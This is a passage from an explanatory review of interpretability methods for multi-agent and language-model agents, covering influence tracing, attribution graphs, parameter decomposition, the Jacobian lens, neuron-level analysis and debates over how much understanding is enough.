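| Landmarks, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% | 48.6% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% | 70.8% |
| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% | 67.7% |

These results are far better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three agents and a fifth with five. However, most of the accuracy comes from the first stage, and the researchers had no earlier method to compare with. Every test failure also had exactly one source, as the method assumes, but real failures may have none. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,600 records of language-model teams in which breakdowns in coordination did as much harm as individual models' errors.

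The evidence for the traced influences is weaker. Shefin and colleagues compared attacks made when the critic indicated a strong, growing influence with the same attacks made when it did not. The first kind should cause longer instability, and did in 71 to 82 per cent of comparisons in the landmark games, but in only 54.5 and 59.7 per cent in StarCraft II, where chance would give about 50 per cent.

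The critic is also separate from the agents' policies, and for HATRPO the researchers fitted one after training. An arrow from agent 3 to agent 1 therefore represents an estimate of how agent 3's actions affect agent 1's prospects, not a path through agent 1's network. Two teams with identical policies could get different arrows if their critics differed.

Correctly identifying what started a group's behavior may be only part of the explanation. When two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, one player's mistaken defection started the pattern, but both players' rules keep it going. Making either player more forgiving, even the one that made no mistake, would eventually end the pattern.

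### Which questions need a trace

To decide whether a question about a group requires looking inside its agents, we can ask whether the answer would change if each network were replaced by a different one with the same policy, as B has the same policy as A. The long-run score of a fixed pair would not change, nor would the order in which agents fail after a forced mistake or the effect of a changed message on the receiver's action. For these questions we need to know the policies and run them together, and a trace is useful mainly if it reveals a rule simple enough to calculate with.

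The replacement could change other answers. The agents might learn different things from the same experience, as A and B did. An engineer who altered one agent's activations to repair the team might get a different result. One network might have processed and rejected a message that never affected the other's activations. Answering these questions requires at least a partial trace.

A group's response to a newcomer with an unfamiliar strategy is harder to predict. If the agents are fixed, their policies determine that response, so in principle no trace is necessary. But if no earlier game included a similar strategy, knowing which features of a partner each network responds to could help predict the group's reaction, just as knowing how the Sokoban network extends its paths helped predict its route.

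## Which methods could trace larger policies?

Researchers could trace the Sokoban network because each of its channels is a map of the board. A language model has no such maps, so tracing it requires different parts that people can name and follow. Researchers have proposed learned features, single neurons, words and pieces of the weights. They have tried these mostly on language models, image models and toy networks, and hardly at all on agents trained together.

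### Features and attribution graphs

Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction across many neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, with strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and the network can discard negative readings.

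A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. From the activations $h$ it computes a long list of feature values $f$, and from these it rebuilds the activations:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

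The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises having many active features. The resulting features describe what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them.

To get at the computation, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a transcoder, which learns to predict what a block of neurons will output from what it receives. They put the transcoder's features in place of the neurons and then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

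$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 2 and a connection of 0.6 to "say Austin", and a "say a capital" feature has activation 1 and a connection of 0.9. "Say Austin" then receives 1.2 from one and 0.9 from the other.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went more directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to the interchange intervention that nobody has yet run on a partner's strategy.

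The method accounts for only part of what the model does. The version of an 18-layer test model with transcoder features gave the same next word fragment as the original on half of the prompts that the original got right without being very confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers add what is missing as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The outputs then match exactly, but the mechanism may still differ. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

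The graphs also take the model's attention as given. They show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word. This would be a serious gap in an explanation of strategic play. If a model defects in round 40 because it attended to a betrayal in round 12, we would want to know why it attended to that round. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features too.

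### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues developed it in 2025. They look for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

Network C from the interchange tests is small enough to show the idea. Its hidden units are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the partner's last two moves, so neither unit holds a single move. But its weights split neatly:

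$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component carries only $x_1$ and the second only $x_2$. If the partner defected in the round before last, $x_1$ is 0, and we can delete the first component without changing either unit. Splitting the matrix by rows would instead give one component per unit. When the partner's two moves differ, we would need both row components, but only one of the components above.

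The components must add up to the whole network, so the method leaves no weights out, but people may not understand each one. The first demonstrations used toy networks whose correct decomposition was known. The method could suit recurrent agents such as those of Weis and colleagues, because a recurrent network applies the same weights in every round. A component that updates an estimate of the partner in round 3 would do the same in round 40.

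Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to follow. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything unnecessary for a given task. For simple Python tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

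One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records whether it was single or double, and an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets. As with the Sokoban network, the trace let researchers predict a mistake that nobody had seen in ordinary use. They expected that a long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did.

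Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These limits would rule out a leading language model but not an agent for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, which needs only tens of thousands of parameters. However, a sparse agent would be a new agent, so even if it learned to cooperate, its circuit would show only one way a network can do so. The agents of Weis and colleagues might do it differently.

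### Words the model is ready to use

To list words that a model was disposed to write, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce.

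This component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations, but it strongly influences what the model reports. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, it answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the J-space part, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest at equal strength.

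The model still writes fluently when its J-space is suppressed, but it performs poorly on more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that well-practised, automatic computations bypass the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will use it. The lens might therefore show no sign that a language model is cooperating out of habit when it sees the word "Cooperate".

The lens also reads only single tokens, the words or word fragments in the model's vocabulary, and no single token means "usually forgives one defection but not two". It does not show how concepts are related either, so a list with "partner", "me" and "exploit" would leave unclear who was exploiting whom. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refined version that picks up intermediate steps more reliably by discarding noisy data, but its output is still a list of tokens.

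An agent that does not use language has a much smaller vocabulary. If its only outputs are "cooperate" and "defect", a lens of this kind could show which action it favored but not why. The lens could show a little more about the PPI agents, which also predict their partner's moves and their own rewards.

### Back to single neurons

Most of these methods replace neurons with some other unit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was often unnecessary because neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

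On this view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one job and then took on related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the combination arbitrary. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be to ignore it.

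Two follow-up studies support parts of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts seem unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output is the same. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

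In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The team also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, then tested whether another model could simulate a neuron from its description, which is a stricter test than asking whether the description sounds right. The simulations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

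A neuron with one function is easier to describe, but a single prediction may still involve too many neurons to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one neuron per second, reading through those the largest model needs for a single token would take more than three days.

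*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as saying that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent may measure different things, since naming what each part does is different from understanding how the parts work together. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels, or 78 per cent, and still couldn't explain when the network switches from one box to another.

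### An agent on live websites

Most of these successes involve a fixed input and one output, whereas an agent acts many times and its actions change what it sees next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tested standard methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that used live websites. The study involved only one agent, but several of the difficulties would also arise in a game.

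At each step the model got a list of available actions, and in 32.6 per cent of 2,071 steps it chose one that wasn't on the list. Often it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, distinguished these mistakes from valid actions with an AUC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the mistakes and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid actions. At those rates, steering would correct about 277 of every 1,000 actions and spoil about 47.

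This repair is useful but explains little. The steering lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so the direction seems to depend partly on the format. Sparse autoencoders that others had trained on ordinary text yielded no interpretable features that guided the mistakes. The best intervention on particular attention heads and layers corrected only 8.9 per cent of the mistakes. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components.

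The part of the input that the model relied on also varied. Scrambling the list of actions changed the model's choice in some valid steps, but not in the half where it had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history. Comparing valid steps with mistaken ones was also difficult, because the two usually came from different pages and tasks. The researchers made matched pairs by deleting the valid action from the list, but the model then made the mistake only 38 per cent of the time. After that step, the two runs in a pair were too different to compare.

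### What a partner adds

Long games make attribution graphs large. About a hundred features are active at each token, so a 20-token prompt has 2,000 active features and about 2 million pairs that an arrow might connect. A 2,000-token game record has 200,000 active features and about 20 billion pairs. Pruning would remove most of these pairs, but it might also remove many small pieces of evidence about the partner that matter only in combination.

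A recurrent network has a different problem because it doesn't keep a record of earlier rounds. Weis and colleagues' agents compress the whole game into 128 numbers that change every round. To trace a move in round 40, researchers might have to follow a slight change made in round 3 across 37 updates.

Because these agents also adapt, the same input can have different effects at different times. An agent might treat an early defection as a sign of a hostile partner but treat one after 38 rounds of cooperation as a mistake, so it could retaliate in the first case and forgive in the second with the same parameters. A graph of the early decision would then be a poor guide to the later one, and an explanation of the policy would have to include how its response changes.

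A change inside one agent can also affect its later actions through its partner's response. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, and we alter one player's activations in round 10 so that it defects. It defects again in round 12, but only because its partner retaliated in round 11. If we replay the partner's moves from the unaltered game instead of letting it respond, the altered player cooperates from round 11 onward. By contrast, a network that stores a plan to defect again two rounds after its first defection would still defect in round 12 with the partner's moves held fixed.

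Researchers therefore need to run such an intervention both ways. Holding the partner's moves fixed shows which effects stay inside the agent's network, though it may create a history that could never occur in play. Letting the partner respond shows the full effect, but the agent then faces a different history of play from the next round on, as in the diverging runs on the websites.

### The multi-agent programme so far

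In early 2025, Poupart and colleagues proposed a research programme for applying these direct methods to trained teams, and called its directions speculative. Versions of some of these ideas have since been tried, usually in simpler settings than they had in mind.

| Proposal | Closest work since |
|---|---|
| Steer agents to make a group more cooperative | Ong and colleagues steered language models in two-player games |
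| Use probes to follow what each agent learns during training | Mon-Williams and colleagues probed agents during games and compared training conditions |
| Intervene on activations to find out what learned messages mean | Lorè and colleagues removed a direction linked to messages, but the messages were in English |
| Trace each agent's contribution backwards through the networks | Shefin and colleagues traced influence backwards, but through a separate critic |
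| Identify teams by comparing agents' internal representations | None apparent |
| Extract the circuit that chooses actions from a network that also estimates rewards | None apparent |

Poupart and colleagues also asked for better ways to evaluate explanations, including tests in situations unlike those in training. The website study supports the need for such tests, because a change of format alone weakened its most successful intervention.

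### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying for a nearly complete account of a network. A 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), makes the original case for doing so. It compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. With that code, researchers might find problems before they occur, perhaps even in models that do not exist yet.

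A partial account of a policy can't rule out behavior it doesn't cover. Suppose researchers find the circuit that makes an agent reciprocate. The agent may also have a second circuit that exploits any partner who has cooperated for fifty rounds, and their account of the first wouldn't reveal it. They would also need to know what the rest of the network does.

The rest of the network is enormous, and a full description of it might be as hard to use as the weights. This is less of a problem than it was a year ago, because AI agents that test and describe neurons, like those of Tigges and colleagues, can now do some of the reading. But someone still has to decide what to ask about the resulting description, and more than one complete description may fit the same network.

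In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now pick problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and use experiments to measure whether a method helps. The main advantage is that they can find out when they are wrong. For example, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

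Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

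Usefulness is a good test only if it is measured under conditions similar to those that matter. The steering direction in the website study appeared to work until someone changed the format. In a multi-agent system, other agents can change the conditions even when no one intends a test. An engineer who knew why the direction worked could better predict when it would stop working.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should start from high-level representations instead of neurons and circuits. People study weather, animals and minds through large-scale patterns, without a complete account of the molecules or cells. A modern network's mechanism may be too complex to reduce to something a person can grasp, but researchers can still find and control representations of honesty or cooperation. The steering results in games support this, because several kinds of generous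 choice responded to the same direction.

However, researchers can easily give such a direction the wrong name. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths, and two vectors that each steered one task but together steered an unrelated one. A direction named "cooperation" because it makes an agent more cooperative at one strength might therefore do something else at another. To find out why, researchers would have to examine how later layers respond to it, which is the kind of low-level work that Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted to postpone.
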